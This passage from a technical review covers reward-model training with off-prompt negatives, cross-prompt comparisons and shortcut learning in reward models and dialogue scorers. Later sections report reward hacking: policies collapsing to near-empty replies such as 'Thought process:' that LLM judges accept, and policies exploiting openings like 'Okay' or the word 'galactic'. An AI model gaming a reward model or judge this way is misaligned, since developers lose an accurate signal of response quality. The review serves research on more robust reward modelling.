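The length-controlled win rates rose by 11 to 22 points, but the raw ones rose by only 2 to 5. RRM's responses were much shorter, and the raw win rate does not adjust for length. Much of the apparent improvement therefore comes from a weaker preference for length. A result from ODIN, which trains separate scores for length and quality, supports this reading. ODIN targets only length, and its DPO policy reached a length-controlled win rate of 48.3%, about three quarters of the way from the ordinary result to RRM's.

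Results were similar for a two-billion-parameter reward model. RRM raised its RewardBench accuracy only from 71.0% to 72.3%, but raised its length-controlled win rate for best-of-64 selection from 47.3% to 60.4%. When both were trained without RRM, the small model had a higher win rate than the nine-billion-parameter model (47.3% against 40.5%), despite scoring almost ten points lower on RewardBench. The small model selected shorter responses from the same policy.

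The ties mattered little. When Liu and colleagues left them out, the length-controlled win rate of the DPO policy fell from 52.5% to 51.7%. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades out of ten, the policy did slightly better without ties (8.44 against 8.31). Both scores were well above the 7.27 obtained with the ordinary reward model.

### The planted phrase

To test the effect of a deliberate artifact, Liu and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the chosen responses in the training data and retrained both kinds of reward model. In the original pairs, the phrase identified the winner every time it appeared. RRM weakens this signal because chosen responses, with or without the phrase, lose when paired with the wrong prompt. Before filtering, the response with the phrase wins only about 56% of the time in pairs that have a winner and in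 which exactly one response has the phrase.

Liu and colleagues then sampled 8 or 64 responses to each AlpacaEval prompt and added the phrase at random to between 5% and 50% of them. If the phrase didn't affect a reward model's scores, the model would select responses containing it about as often as they occur. RRM selected them less often than the ordinary model did. They found the same pattern with an emoji after adding both bold type and emojis to the training data.

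This is good evidence that off-prompt responses can weaken a shortcut that developers haven't identified, because nothing in RRM refers to the phrase. But the phrase was an easy case, since it had no connection with quality. Length is sometimes connected with quality, because a longer response can contain more of what the user asked for.

### Could the larger training set explain the gain?

RRM's training set is 3.4 times as large as the original. With batches of 128, one pass takes about 18,750 updates instead of 5,470. Some of the gain in accuracy could come from this additional training.

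Repeating the original pairs would probably not have had the same effect, since Liu and colleagues found that one pass gave the best results. The test without ties also counts against size alone as the explanation, because the smaller training set gave almost the same results. Size is an especially poor explanation for the shorter responses, because more pairs of the original kind would have contained the same excess of long winners.

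A fairer test would add 1.7 million new on-prompt pairs, or apply RRM's filter to on-prompt pairs only. Part of RRM's advantage may come from its filter, which selects the examples to train on. Mao and colleagues obtained larger gains than RRM without training on any mismatched responses, using a method that starts with on-prompt pairs that have a small prompt-free gap.

### RRM in other groups' experiments

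Two other groups have used RRM as a baseline. Both applied it to pointwise reward models, so their results are more relevant to most reward modelling than the original experiment, which used a pairwise model. Mao and colleagues trained on 300,000 of Liu and colleagues' pairs and found that RRM raised RewardBench scores by five points with Llama 3 8B and four with Mistral 7B. They averaged three runs, and the standard deviations were between one and three points. When they trained on SHP, the Reddit dataset, the gains were four and three points.

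In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used just 70,000 pairs from the same source with the Gemma 2 models. The Bradley–Terry loss has no label for a tie, so for tied pairs they penalised the squared difference between the two scores.

| Experiment | Base model | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
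| Liu and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | +14.0 | +5.4 | −4.0 | +3.5 |
| Liu and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | +6.5 | 0.0 | −2.2 | +1.2 |
| Mao and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | +6 | +8 | +4 | +5 |
| Mao and colleagues | Mistral 7B | +3 | +5 | +1 | +4 |
| Mao and colleagues, SHP | Llama 3 8B | +6 | +8 | +2 | +4 |
| Mao and colleagues, SHP | Mistral 7B | +4 | +3 | −1 | +3 |
| Lu and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | +4.6 | −8.8 | +8.5 | +1.3 |
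| Lu and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | +2.4 | −14.3 | +13.3 | 0.0 |

The figures are changes in percentage points relative to ordinary training. Chat Hard improved every time. For Safety and Reasoning, Lu and colleagues found the reverse of the original result, which looks like a serious disagreement about what RRM does. But the absolute scores of the nine-billion-parameter models show that the two RRM models were nearly the same:

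| Reward model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, Liu and colleagues | 97.8% | 51.5% | 78.5% | 94.6% |
| Ordinary, Lu and colleagues | 96.4% | 63.4% | 89.7% | 82.9% |
| RRM, Liu and colleagues | 96.5% | 65.6% | 83.9% | 90.6% |
| RRM, Lu and colleagues | 97.2% | 68.0% | 81.0% | 91.4% |

The two RRM models score within three points of each other in every category, even though one is pairwise and the other pointwise, and one was trained on ten times as many original pairs. The ordinary models differ by up to 12 points, so the disagreement comes mostly from how well the ordinary models do at each task. The RRM scores differ more for the two-billion-parameter models, by up to nine points in Reasoning.

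The theory would predict the fall in Safety that Lu and colleagues found, because they trained a pointwise model and stock refusals often appear as off-prompt negatives. But Safety improved in the experiments by Mao and colleagues, who also trained pointwise models. Their ordinary models scored much lower on Safety to begin with (0.67 and 0.60 on the mixed data), so other improvements may have outweighed any damage to refusals.

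Mao and colleagues also report AlpacaEval results that one would not expect from Liu and colleagues' experiment. In best-of-4 selection, RRM slightly raised the length-controlled win rate but lowered the raw win rate, which is not corrected for length, from 42.5% to 38.4%. With 32 responses, the raw win rate was almost unchanged.

### Training on mismatched text alone

RRM always includes human preferences. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, removed them and trained reward models on web pages about mathematics. Their method has four steps:

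1. Join the pages into one long text and cut it into chunks of 1,536 tokens.
2. Split each chunk into a prefix of 512 tokens, which serves as the prompt, and a continuation of 1,024 tokens, which serves as the response.
3. Take a batch of B chunks and score every prefix with every continuation.
4. Train the model to score each prefix's own continuation above the other B − 1.

If pᵢ is a prefix and cᵢ its continuation, the loss is

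loss = average over all i and j ≠ i of −log σ(r(pᵢ, cᵢ) − r(pᵢ, cⱼ))

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with in-batch negatives. Fan and colleagues add a centring penalty of 0.01 times the average squared score of the right continuation, plus the same for the wrong ones. A batch of 32 takes 1,024 runs of the reward model. That much computation makes in-batch negatives unattractive for large datasets, but the training text here was only 11 million tokens, or roughly 7,000 chunks.

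The table shows the gain in RewardBench 2 accuracy, in points, for variations of the method tested on Llama 3.2 3B, a base model without instruction training. Unless stated otherwise, the batch size is 32, and splits can fall in the middle of a sentence.

| Variation | Maths | Safety | Other domains | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch of 8 | +9.6 | +3.4 | +0.6 | +1.0 |
| Batch of 16 | +10.7 | +8.3 | +7.7 | +6.7 |
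| Batch of 32 | +16.1 | +5.4 | +7.4 | +7.7 |
| Splits only between sentences | +4.6 | +1.7 | +3.5 | +0.8 |
| No centring penalty | +16.9 | +5.9 | +8.6 | +6.4 |
| Lower-quality web pages | +14.2 | +4.4 | +5.1 | +5.3 |

Larger batches helped most in maths. In other areas, increasing the batch size beyond 16 brought little improvement. Fan and colleagues used a batch of eight for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model that was already instruction-tuned, because they found that larger batches added very little.

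How the text was split had the largest effect. Allowing splits within sentences raised the overall gain from 0.8 to 7.7 points, which the paper attributes to harder negatives. Keeping sentences whole meant discarding many passages, so the chunks in a batch came from unrelated pages. When splits could fall within sentences, many chunks in a batch were neighbouring parts of the same page, with the same topic, notation and style. These chunks are the web-text equivalent of near-prompt negatives, and the model has to check whether a continuation follows from the prefix instead of whether it is on the same subject.

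This explanation is plausible and agrees with the retrieval results, but the experiment changed more than the difficulty of the negatives. If a prefix ends mid-sentence, the right continuation completes the sentence and most wrong ones don't, a grammatical clue that would make the task easier. A cleaner test would keep the splits the same and vary only whether the negatives come from the same page.

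### What the centring penalty does

With the Bradley–Terry loss alone, a wider gap always lowers the loss, so training can keep pushing the scores of easy pairs further apart. The penalty adds to the loss as scores move away from zero. For a pair that the model can always tell apart, the combined loss is lowest when the two scores are about 3.4 apart and centered on zero. In practice, the gap settled at around 4.

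Fan and colleagues tested the penalty's effect on best-of-N selection by having reward models choose among Llama 3.1 8B's solutions to the school-level problems in GSM8K. Without the penalty, the best accuracy for any N from 1 to 32 was 2.8 points higher than an untrained reward model's. With the penalty, it was more than 5 points higher. Accuracy with the penalty rose with N and then levelled off, whereas accuracy without it peaked at a small N and eventually fell below that of choosing at random.

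One suggestion is that the penalty prevents a few responses from getting extremely high scores for no good reason. The penalty must have changed the order of the responses, because shrinking all scores by the same factor would leave every selection unchanged. The result is also a reason for caution about benchmarks, since the model without the penalty gained slightly more in all three groups of RewardBench 2 domains but was much worse at selecting from many responses.

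### How large the gains really are

For each gain in the table, Fan and colleagues tested the model repeatedly during training and reported the best result. Different columns can therefore come from different points in training, which explains how the model without centring could have the larger gain in every group of domains but the smaller one overall. Choosing the best point on the test data also makes the gains look larger than a developer could expect in advance.

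Before training, the reward model was a language model with a randomly initialised scoring layer. Five random initialisations averaged about 26% accuracy on RewardBench 2 (95% confidence interval 22% to 30%), close to the 25% expected from guessing. The 3B model reached 36.2% after training. A Skywork reward model of the same size, trained on 26 million curated preference pairs, scored 74.7%.

Reward models built on stronger starting models did better. Those based on instruction-trained Qwen models scored 46.2% with three billion parameters and 57.0% with seven billion. The seven-billion version also matched or beat at least one of two Skywork models in several best-of-N tests, including some on competition maths.

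The benefit was smaller in reinforcement learning. Fan and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on the MATH dataset of competition problems, using different reward models to score its solutions. Its accuracy rose from 26.8% to 42.0% with their seven-billion-parameter reward model, and to 39.9% with the same reward model before any training on web text. The mismatched continuations therefore accounted for only about two of the 15 points. With the two Skywork reward models, accuracy reached 41.9% and 43.9%.

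In theory, a reward model trained on random mismatches learns only how specific a continuation is to its prefix, not whether it is correct. The large gain on maths items suggests that correct continuations in maths also tend to be more specific to their prefixes, perhaps because a wrong step follows less naturally from the previous ones. Negatives from the same page would strengthen this effect. The gap from Skywork's scores suggests that most of what a model learns from human preferences can't be learned from mismatched text, though part of the gap is due to the small amount of text used.

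### Comparing responses that each keep their own prompt

In RRM and the web-text method, the reward model scores a response with a prompt other than its own. Another way to compare across prompts is to keep each response with its own prompt and compare how well each response answers its prompt.

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Preference Optimization*, used such comparisons to train policies directly, without a reward model. Their method extends DPO, which treats the policy π as an implicit reward model:

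r(x, y) = β · log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

Here π₀ is the starting model and Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so the last term is a fixed offset for each prompt. DPO can ignore this offset because it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Yin and colleagues compare every chosen response in a batch with every rejected response, including those for other prompts, where the offsets do not cancel. They still omit the offsets because they assume that similar prompts have similar ones, and they give less weight to comparisons between dissimilar prompts. The weight is proportional to exp(−d/τ), where d is the distance between vector representations of the two prompts and τ controls how quickly the weight declines as d increases.

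Researchers trained Mistral 7B on a dataset of conversations from Anthropic, then had GPT-4 compare the trained model's answers with the preferred responses in the test data.

| Comparisons used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Same prompt only (DPO) | 72.3% |
| All, with equal weights | 68.4% |
| All, with 80% of the weight on the same prompt | 69.9% |
| All, weighted by prompt similarity | 78.5% |
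| As above, after shuffling chosen and rejected responses separately | 75.0% |

Comparing responses across random prompts made the policy worse, but it improved when the prompts were similar. One likely reason is that a rejected response to an easy question can be better than a chosen response to a hard one, so the label is often wrong when the prompts have little in common. The method's advantage also depended on having enough prompts to compare. With two prompts per GPU instead of eight, its win rate was 71.5%, slightly below DPO's.

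The weights complicate the comparison with DPO because they multiply the difference in rewards before it enters the logistic function, which has the same effect as a smaller β. With eight prompts and equal weights, β effectively falls from 0.1 to 0.0125. Some of the difference between the rows could therefore come from β, which controls how far the policy moves from its starting point. The gains also varied by task. On summarisation, the method reached 50.0%, against 48.8% for DPO.

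Yin and colleagues infer the cross-prompt labels from same-prompt ones. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, propose collecting them directly by showing a labeller two prompts, each with its response, and asking which response is better for its own prompt. They point out that the Bradley–Terry model was designed for tournaments in which any two players can meet, and that it does not require both responses to answer the same prompt.

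Their reason is that cross-prompt comparisons are easier to label correctly. Two responses from the same language model to the same prompt are often about equally good, and labellers make more mistakes when the difference is small. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more, because the model handles some prompts better than others. Suppose quality follows a normal distribution within each prompt, and the chance of a correct label is σ(β · difference in quality), where β now stands for the labeller's skill. If β and the standard deviation within a prompt are both 1, about 67.5% of same-prompt labels are correct. If average quality also varies between prompts by as much as quality varies within them, 72.5% of cross-prompt labels are correct. Sun and colleagues prove a more general version for any symmetric distribution with a single peak, provided that accuracy rises with the difference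 in quality at a diminishing rate.

The proof assumes that only the difference in quality affects accuracy, but people may find it harder to compare an answer about eggs with an answer about a peace treaty than to compare two answers about eggs. Labels that are more often correct are also not necessarily more useful, because cross-prompt comparisons partly measure which prompt the language model handles better, which is irrelevant to choosing between responses to one prompt.

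A prompt's offset, the constant added to the scores of all its responses, matters when a developer compares scores across prompts. Cross-prompt labels determine these offsets, which ordinary pairs and RRM's examples cannot do. Sun and colleagues show that with enough cross-prompt labels, the scores approach the true rewards up to a single constant for the whole dataset.

### Rewarding fit without mismatched pairs

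Lu and colleagues share RRM's aim of making rewards depend more on the prompt, but they use no off-prompt negatives. They first train a decoder to reconstruct the prompt from the response. The decoder takes features that a language model computes from the response and predicts the model's internal representation of the prompt. The squared error of this prediction measures how badly the response fits the prompt. To discourage the decoder from relying on style, they train it on 20,000 prompts with four responses each, three of them from different language models.

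The decoder's error reflects how well a response fits its prompt and almost nothing about its quality. When Lu and colleagues had a language model rewrite good responses to be longer or more flattering, the original had the lower error 87.7% of the time. When they compared chosen and rejected responses, the chosen one had the lower error 48.7% of the time, no better than guessing. The theory predicts this for any measure based on how well a response identifies its prompt.

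They then add the errors s₊ and s₋ of the chosen and rejected responses to the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) + k · (s₊ − s₋))

If the chosen response fits the prompt better than the rejected one, s₊ is smaller than s₋ and the last term is negative, so the reward model needs a wider gap between their scores to reach the same loss. A flexible enough model learns the ordinary score minus k times the error. This adds a bonus for fitting the prompt, and the human labels determine the rest of the score.

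This bonus can be harmful when the right response is a refusal, because a refusal often reveals little about the request. Lu and colleagues therefore switch the bonus off when the chosen response fits the prompt much worse than the rejected one does, which happens in about 7% of pairs. Safety accuracy still fell from 89.7% to 88.2% for the nine-billion-parameter model and from 83.2% to 79.1% for the smaller one. These drops are much smaller than those they measured for RRM.

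When Lu and colleagues weighted the RewardBench categories by size, the nine-billion-parameter model scored 86.8% overall, against 85.9% for RRM and 83.2% for ordinary training. With two billion parameters, RRM was slightly ahead (75.5% to 74.5%). In best-of-8 selection, the length-controlled win rate rose only slightly, from 48.3% to 49.9%, and the raw win rate didn't change.

A more direct test compared long rewrites that stayed on topic with long rewrites that drifted slightly off topic. The ordinary reward model preferred the on-topic version only 50.0% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the model with the fit bonus. The test used only about a hundred helpfulness examples, but it suggests that reward models can miss slight drift even though they usually give low scores to completely unrelated responses. Random off-prompt negatives contain no examples of such drift.

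## Which shortcuts do easy negatives remove, and which do they teach?

Off-prompt negatives weaken shortcuts that depend on the response alone, such as a preference for long answers. But a model can reject most random negatives by checking whether the response is on topic, so training on them may teach that shortcut instead. This happened to dialogue-scoring models in 2020 and 2021. After training on random negatives, one of them accepted more than half of the irrelevant replies that reused words from the conversation. The evidence that reward models have the same problem is less direct, and they also train on ordinary preference pairs.

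### Length and topic in a worked case

Suppose a developer has 1,000 ordinary pairs, each with one long response and one short one, and the long response won 800 of them. A model can get 80% of these pairs right by length alone, and Mao and colleagues' experiment with length-biased Reddit data suggests that ordinary training does pick up this cue. The developer now adds 1,000 mismatched pairs, in which the chosen response to a prompt beats the chosen response to some other prompt. Again one response is long and the other short, but the winner is the long one only half the time. Three simple rules would do as follows on the combined data:

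- Picking the longer response gets 65% right (80% of the ordinary pairs and 50% of the mismatched ones).
- Picking the on-topic response, and guessing if both are on topic, gets 75% right.
- Picking the on-topic response, and the longer one if both are on topic, gets 90% right.

The last rule is the most accurate, and within a prompt it is just as biased towards length as the first. To see how far training pushes a model towards it, take a reward model with only two features:

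r(x, y) = a · (1 if y is long) + b · (1 if y is on topic)

Both responses in an ordinary pair are on topic, so b cancels there. For a given b, the average Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when

σ(a) = 0.8 − ½ · [σ(a − b) − σ(−a − b)]

Here σ(a) is the predicted chance that the longer of two on-topic responses wins. The term in brackets comes from the mismatched pairs and shrinks towards zero as b grows.

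| Training data | Weight on topic (b) | Best weight on length (a) | Predicted chance that the longer on-topic response wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | any | 1.39 | 80% |
| With mismatched pairs | 0 | 0.62 | 65% |
| With mismatched pairs | 2 | 0.87 | 70% |
| With mismatched pairs | 5 | 1.32 | 79% |

The mismatched pairs more than halve the weight the model puts on length, but only while it cannot recognise the topic. Once it can, it gets those pairs right regardless of length, so they no longer correct the length bias and the bias returns.

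In real training, the length bias need not return in full. It did not with RRM, whose policies wrote much shorter responses. This may be because RRM's filter had discarded the easiest mismatched pairs.

Mismatched pairs may also teach the model little about correctness. If the model scores the egg answer 5 points above the sentence about the Peace of Westphalia on topic alone, the slope of the loss is only about 0.007, so the pair does little to train the model to check the number of minutes. Its accuracy on mismatched pairs can approach 100% without improving its ability to choose between six minutes and eleven beyond what it learned from ordinary pairs.

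### Dialogue scorers that matched words

The closest precedent is automatic dialogue scoring, in which a model estimates whether a reply fits a conversation. Researchers usually trained these scorers with real replies as positives and replies from other conversations as negatives, with no equivalent of on-prompt rejected responses.

Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*, built the DailyDialog++ dataset to test such scorers. They had annotators write five irrelevant replies to each of about 11,000 conversations, using words from the conversation or words related to them. In one conversation, somebody claims they can do 30 push-ups a minute, and one of the irrelevant replies is "Push up the window and look out for a minute".

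The table shows how often two scorers correctly classified replies as relevant or irrelevant. Half of the replies in each test were relevant, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. DEB is a version of the language model BERT with 110 million parameters, and RUBER-Large is an older kind of network with 236 million.

| Scorer | Negatives in training | Test with random negatives | Test with word-sharing negatives |
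|---|---|---|---|
| DEB | Random | 88.3% | 66.8% |
| DEB | Word-sharing | 86.2% | 82.0% |
| DEB | Both | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| RUBER-Large | Random | 82.4% | 68.9% |
| RUBER-Large | Word-sharing | 64.0% | 90.5% |
| RUBER-Large | Both | 79.9% | 86.5% |

The 66.8% in the first row makes DEB look better than it was, because it also counts the relevant replies, most of which DEB recognised. DEB rejected only 45.6% of the irrelevant replies that shared words with the conversation.

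More random negatives did little to improve DEB's accuracy against word-sharing negatives. Before training DEB on their own dataset, Sai and colleagues trained it on 654 million Reddit exchanges, with an equal number of random replies as negatives. This raised its accuracy from 72.7% to 84.2% against random negatives, but only from 58.1% to 59.8% against word-sharing ones. In another test, they kept only the nouns in relevant replies. DEB still accepted 60% of these, compared with 88% of the intact replies. Two versions of RUBER accepted only 28%, so scorers differed in how much they relied on isolated words.

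Sai and colleagues added hard negatives, replies that share words with the conversation, to DEB's training data. Doing this for just 100 conversations raised the proportion of these replies that DEB rejected from 45.6% to 70.9%.

But hard negatives can teach shortcuts too. The annotators' irrelevant replies averaged 13.8 words and the relevant ones 10.1, so a scorer could have learned to treat long replies as irrelevant. This may partly explain why RUBER-Large did so badly on random negatives after training only on word-sharing ones. The random negatives were relevant replies to other conversations, so they weren't longer than relevant replies.

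Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham (2021), in *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation*, trained a BERT scorer on the same dataset with several kinds of automatic negatives. They also measured how closely its scores followed people's ratings of 1,500 replies, most of them written by dialogue systems.

| Negatives in training | Test with word-sharing negatives | Test with random negatives | Correlation with human ratings |
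|---|---|---|---|
| Random only | 77.8% | 89.3% | 0.30 |
| Random, plus small rule-based edits of good replies | 77.2% | 88.6% | 0.32 |
| Random, plus BM25 results | 84.4% | 87.7% | 0.31 |
| Random, plus real replies with some words replaced by a language model | 87.5% | 88.3% | 0.34 |
| Random, plus replies generated from keywords | 87.0% | 89.3% | 0.38 |
| Random, plus replies written by annotators | 91.2% | 88.0% | 0.35 |

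The correlations with human ratings are a reason to be cautious about the results of the word-sharing test. Negatives made by small edits, such as swapping a name or negating a sentence, did not improve accuracy on that test, but they raised the correlation slightly more than BM25 negatives did. Replies written by annotators gave the best accuracy on the test, which was made up of other annotator-written replies, but not the best correlation. Gupta and colleagues point out that dialogue systems make mistakes that people rarely think of writing, such as answering as the wrong speaker.

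Researchers still use DailyDialog++. *DRE* (2025), which combines small and large language models to score dialogue, uses it for testing, along with two datasets for which GPT-4 wrote the adversarial replies.

These studies directly support the worry that models trained with only random negatives learn topic matching. They are weaker evidence about a reward model that also learns from on-prompt pairs, where both responses usually share the prompt's vocabulary. RRM's consistent gains on Chat Hard, where wrong answers are often about nearly the same subject, also suggest that models trained with it learned more than topic matching. Its results on Reasoning were mixed.

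### Harder negatives can suppress an easy feature

Replacing all random negatives with harder ones to discourage topic matching can create a new weakness. After training only on word-sharing negatives, RUBER-Large could no longer reliably reject random replies. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, found a similar trade-off in image models and proved a result that helps to explain it.

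Robinson and colleagues trained networks with the contrastive loss to recognise two altered copies of the same image among other images. Each image had one of ten colours, one of ten shapes and one of ten textures. They then tested how well a simple classifier could predict each feature from the network's output. With easy negatives, the networks represented colour well but shape and texture badly. Harder negatives improved shape and texture but made colour worse. A lower training loss went with fewer errors on colour but more on shape and texture, so the loss was a poor measure of what the network had learned.

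Their proof concerns features that the positive and all the negatives share. If the features are independent and evenly distributed, and the number of negatives is unlimited, every network that minimises the loss discards the shared features completely. By analogy, a reward model trained only on near-prompt negatives could lose the ability to recognise the topic.

A reward model is unlikely to lose that ability completely, because it starts from a language model that already represents topics and often trains for only one pass. DEB, which had far more pretraining than RUBER-Large, lost only two points on random negatives after training on word-sharing ones alone. When Sai and colleagues mixed the two kinds, DEB did well on both tests, while RUBER-Large still lost more than two points on random negatives. The trade-off seems to depend on the model as well as the negatives.

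Robinson and colleagues also propose a remedy. They compute the loss a second time after lowering the positive's score and raising each negative's score by a fixed amount, and then average the two losses. In their tests on coloured shapes, this improved all three features at once. With the Bradley–Terry loss, the second term would be

−log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) − m)

where m is a fixed margin. An easy pair would then keep affecting the model for longer. With a margin of 3, the slope at a gap of 5 would be 0.12 instead of 0.007. But in a mismatched pair, a reward model could make up the margin by putting even more weight on topic, so the benefit might not carry over from images.

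### Near-empty responses that score well

Some language-model judges accept responses with no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed this when a policy's training collapsed. The judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, received a question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and decided whether the response agreed with the reference. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, often just an opening such as "Thought process:", and the judge kept marking them correct.

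Zhao and colleagues then tried ten near-empty responses, including a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution", on five sets of questions. On average, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted 67% of them, Llama 3 70B accepted 81%, GPT-4o accepted 15% and Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 12%. GPT-4o's highest rate was on GSM8K, where it accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step" 54% of the time.

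This looks like judging by surface features, but topic matching cannot explain it. A colon shares no vocabulary with any question, so a model that only matched topics would reject it. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the judge's input, the Qwen model's error rate fell from 88% to zero on GSM8K, but only from 62% to 50% on a set of general reasoning questions. The judge may have been partly checking the reference answer against the question, and so overlooked the response.

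To correct the problem, they had GPT-4o mini answer 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each answer and labelled it incorrect. In one, GPT-4o mini wrote that the solution requires "the mode, median, and average of the donation amounts". They added these negatives to 160,000 ordinary examples and trained a new judge.

| Judge with 7 billion parameters | Near-empty responses accepted, average | Worst case |
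|---|---|---|
| No training as a judge | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| 160,000 ordinary examples | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, plus 20,000 first sentences | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Most of the improvement came from the ordinary examples, which already included many wrong answers. The first sentences removed most of what remained, even though they included none of the ten test responses. Agreement with human judgements hardly changed.

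These added negatives are almost the opposite of random off-prompt responses because they repeat the question's terms without answering it. Topic matching would favour them, so training on them must discourage it. Random off-prompt responses are usually complete answers to other questions, and would teach a model little about responses that answer nothing. The judges in this study also differ from most reward models because they had a reference answer and gave a verdict in words. The experiment is therefore better evidence that easily made, targeted negatives work than that random ones cause harm.

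### When a correction moves the problem elsewhere

Removing one shortcut can lead a policy to exploit another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues demonstrated this with a length penalty in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). They trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning with a Skywork reward model and subtracted a fixed amount from the reward for every 100 tokens.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
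|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the policy expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 41% |

Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the level of the starting model, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the change. One likely explanation is that the penalty discouraged the policy from hedging, because qualifications add length. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only that test and the length would have considered the correction a success.

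A length penalty acts on one feature, while off-prompt negatives make every feature that doesn't depend on the prompt less useful. The experiment is therefore only an analogy for what might happen with RRM. If RRM did lead a model to swap old shortcuts for new ones, the obvious candidates for the new ones would be features that suggest a match with the prompt, such as restating the question or repeating its key terms.

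In a result closer to the worked case, the same paper by Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published method that adjusts a reward model's scores to remove their correlation with length. When they pooled AlpacaEval responses to all prompts, the adjustment reduced the average strength of that correlation across five reward models from 0.32 to 0.04. But within individual prompts, four of the five adjusted models tended to score shorter responses higher, and three of those four had a stronger length bias than before the adjustment. As with the mismatched pairs, a feature can be unrelated to the score across a whole dataset and still affect the choice between two responses to one prompt.

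Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can reliably detect substitution. They construct four starting policies with the same reward model and the same correction, so any fixed test gives the same result for all four. After training, the correction works for the first policy. For the second, it improves quality but also shifts another unwanted feature. For the third, it shifts that feature and lowers quality, and for the fourth, it lowers quality without shifting that feature. To tell these outcomes apart, a developer has to examine the trained policy's responses and measure features other than the one they corrected.

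They found that none of 30 published works on reducing bias reported enough to rule out substitution. RRM was among those that improved the measured quality of a policy's responses, but the only other feature tracked in those responses was length, which RRM also targeted.

One shortcut can also replace another when developers correct the training pairs instead of the score. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained policies for clinical counselling and creative writing until their reward kept rising while their benchmark scores fell. About 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

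For counselling, they listed the flaws that the policy had exploited and built about 15,000 new pairs. In each pair, the preferred response had none of the flaws and the rejected response to the same prompt had at least one. They added these to about 30,000 original pairs and retrained the reward model, but its test accuracy only rose from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained a new policy on it, the reward still ended up rising while the benchmark score fell, and most of the flaws the new policy exploited were different from the earlier ones.

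Baldo and colleagues did not try off-prompt negatives, which might do better against habits like these. RRM did weaken a preference that Liu and colleagues had planted for a similar opening phrase. A developer could test whether the policy would then turn to echoing the prompt by training one policy with a reward model that used off-prompt negatives and another with one that didn't, and comparing how much of the prompt's wording each policy repeats in its wrong answers.

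## How can harder negatives be found or written for a reward model?

A developer can get harder negatives than random off-prompt responses by using responses to similar prompts, writing new prompts that change which response is best, editing good responses to make them worse, or searching for responses that the reward model misjudges. Edited responses have the strongest experimental support so far. In one comparison, they improved accuracy on factual errors, while random off-prompt responses did not. Pairs can also be too hard. When researchers trained policies directly on preferences, leaving out the hardest pairs improved the results considerably, but it is unclear whether this applies to reward models.

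### Responses to similar prompts

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, built a test called Contrast Instructions from pairs of prompts that look alike but need different answers. In one pair, the first prompt asks for the three primary colours in subtractive colour models (cyan, magenta and yellow) and the second for those in additive models (red, green and blue). The pairs come from four preference datasets covering Stack Exchange questions, translation, summarisation and paraphrasing. Shen and colleagues turned each prompt into a vector and kept pairs with a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.9, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Prompts above that range may mean the same thing, which would make each response a false negative for the other prompt.

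The reward model has to pick the right response for a given prompt and, in a separate test, the right prompt for a given response. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Llama model on each dataset and averaged the results.

| | Picks the right response | Picks the right prompt | Accuracy on ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 53.6% | 49.4% | 75.6% |
| Synonyms and averaging | 57.3% | 54.1% | 76.2% |
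| Near-prompt pairs added | 64.2% | 62.9% | 76.6% |
| People, without a search engine | 82.8% | 81.7% | |
| People, with a search engine | 96.3% | 96.1% | |

After ordinary training, the reward models did little better than guessing at picking either the right prompt or the right response. Their poor results on prompts are not surprising, because ordinary pairs compare two responses to the same prompt, so training doesn't constrain how scores compare across prompts. That doesn't explain their poor results on responses, which they were trained to pick.

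The second row shows a remedy without near-prompt negatives. During training, Shen and colleagues replaced words in the responses with synonyms. When scoring a response, they averaged its score with those of very similar training examples. This helped a little, but adding near-prompt pairs built from the training data helped more. Shen and colleagues call that comparison unfair because the new pairs have the same form as the test.

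A better test is whether the near-prompt pairs improve a policy. The researchers trained two policies on Stack Exchange questions, one with the ordinary reward model and one with the reward model that had learned from near-prompt pairs. On 500 questions, human raters preferred the second policy's answer 42.2% of the time and the first policy's 31.1%, and were unsure about the rest. Ratings of usefulness rose from 50.9% to 57.8%, while relevance stayed at about 92%. Both policies kept to the topic, so the benefit came from choosing better among relevant answers. But the researchers didn't test adding the same number of ordinary pairs instead, so some of the gain may come from having more data.

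This method takes almost no extra work if the dataset contains enough similar prompts. If it doesn't, a language model can write them, as Wang and colleagues did for Nemotron-Cascade. Fan and colleagues' method uses neighbouring passages from one web page for a similar purpose.

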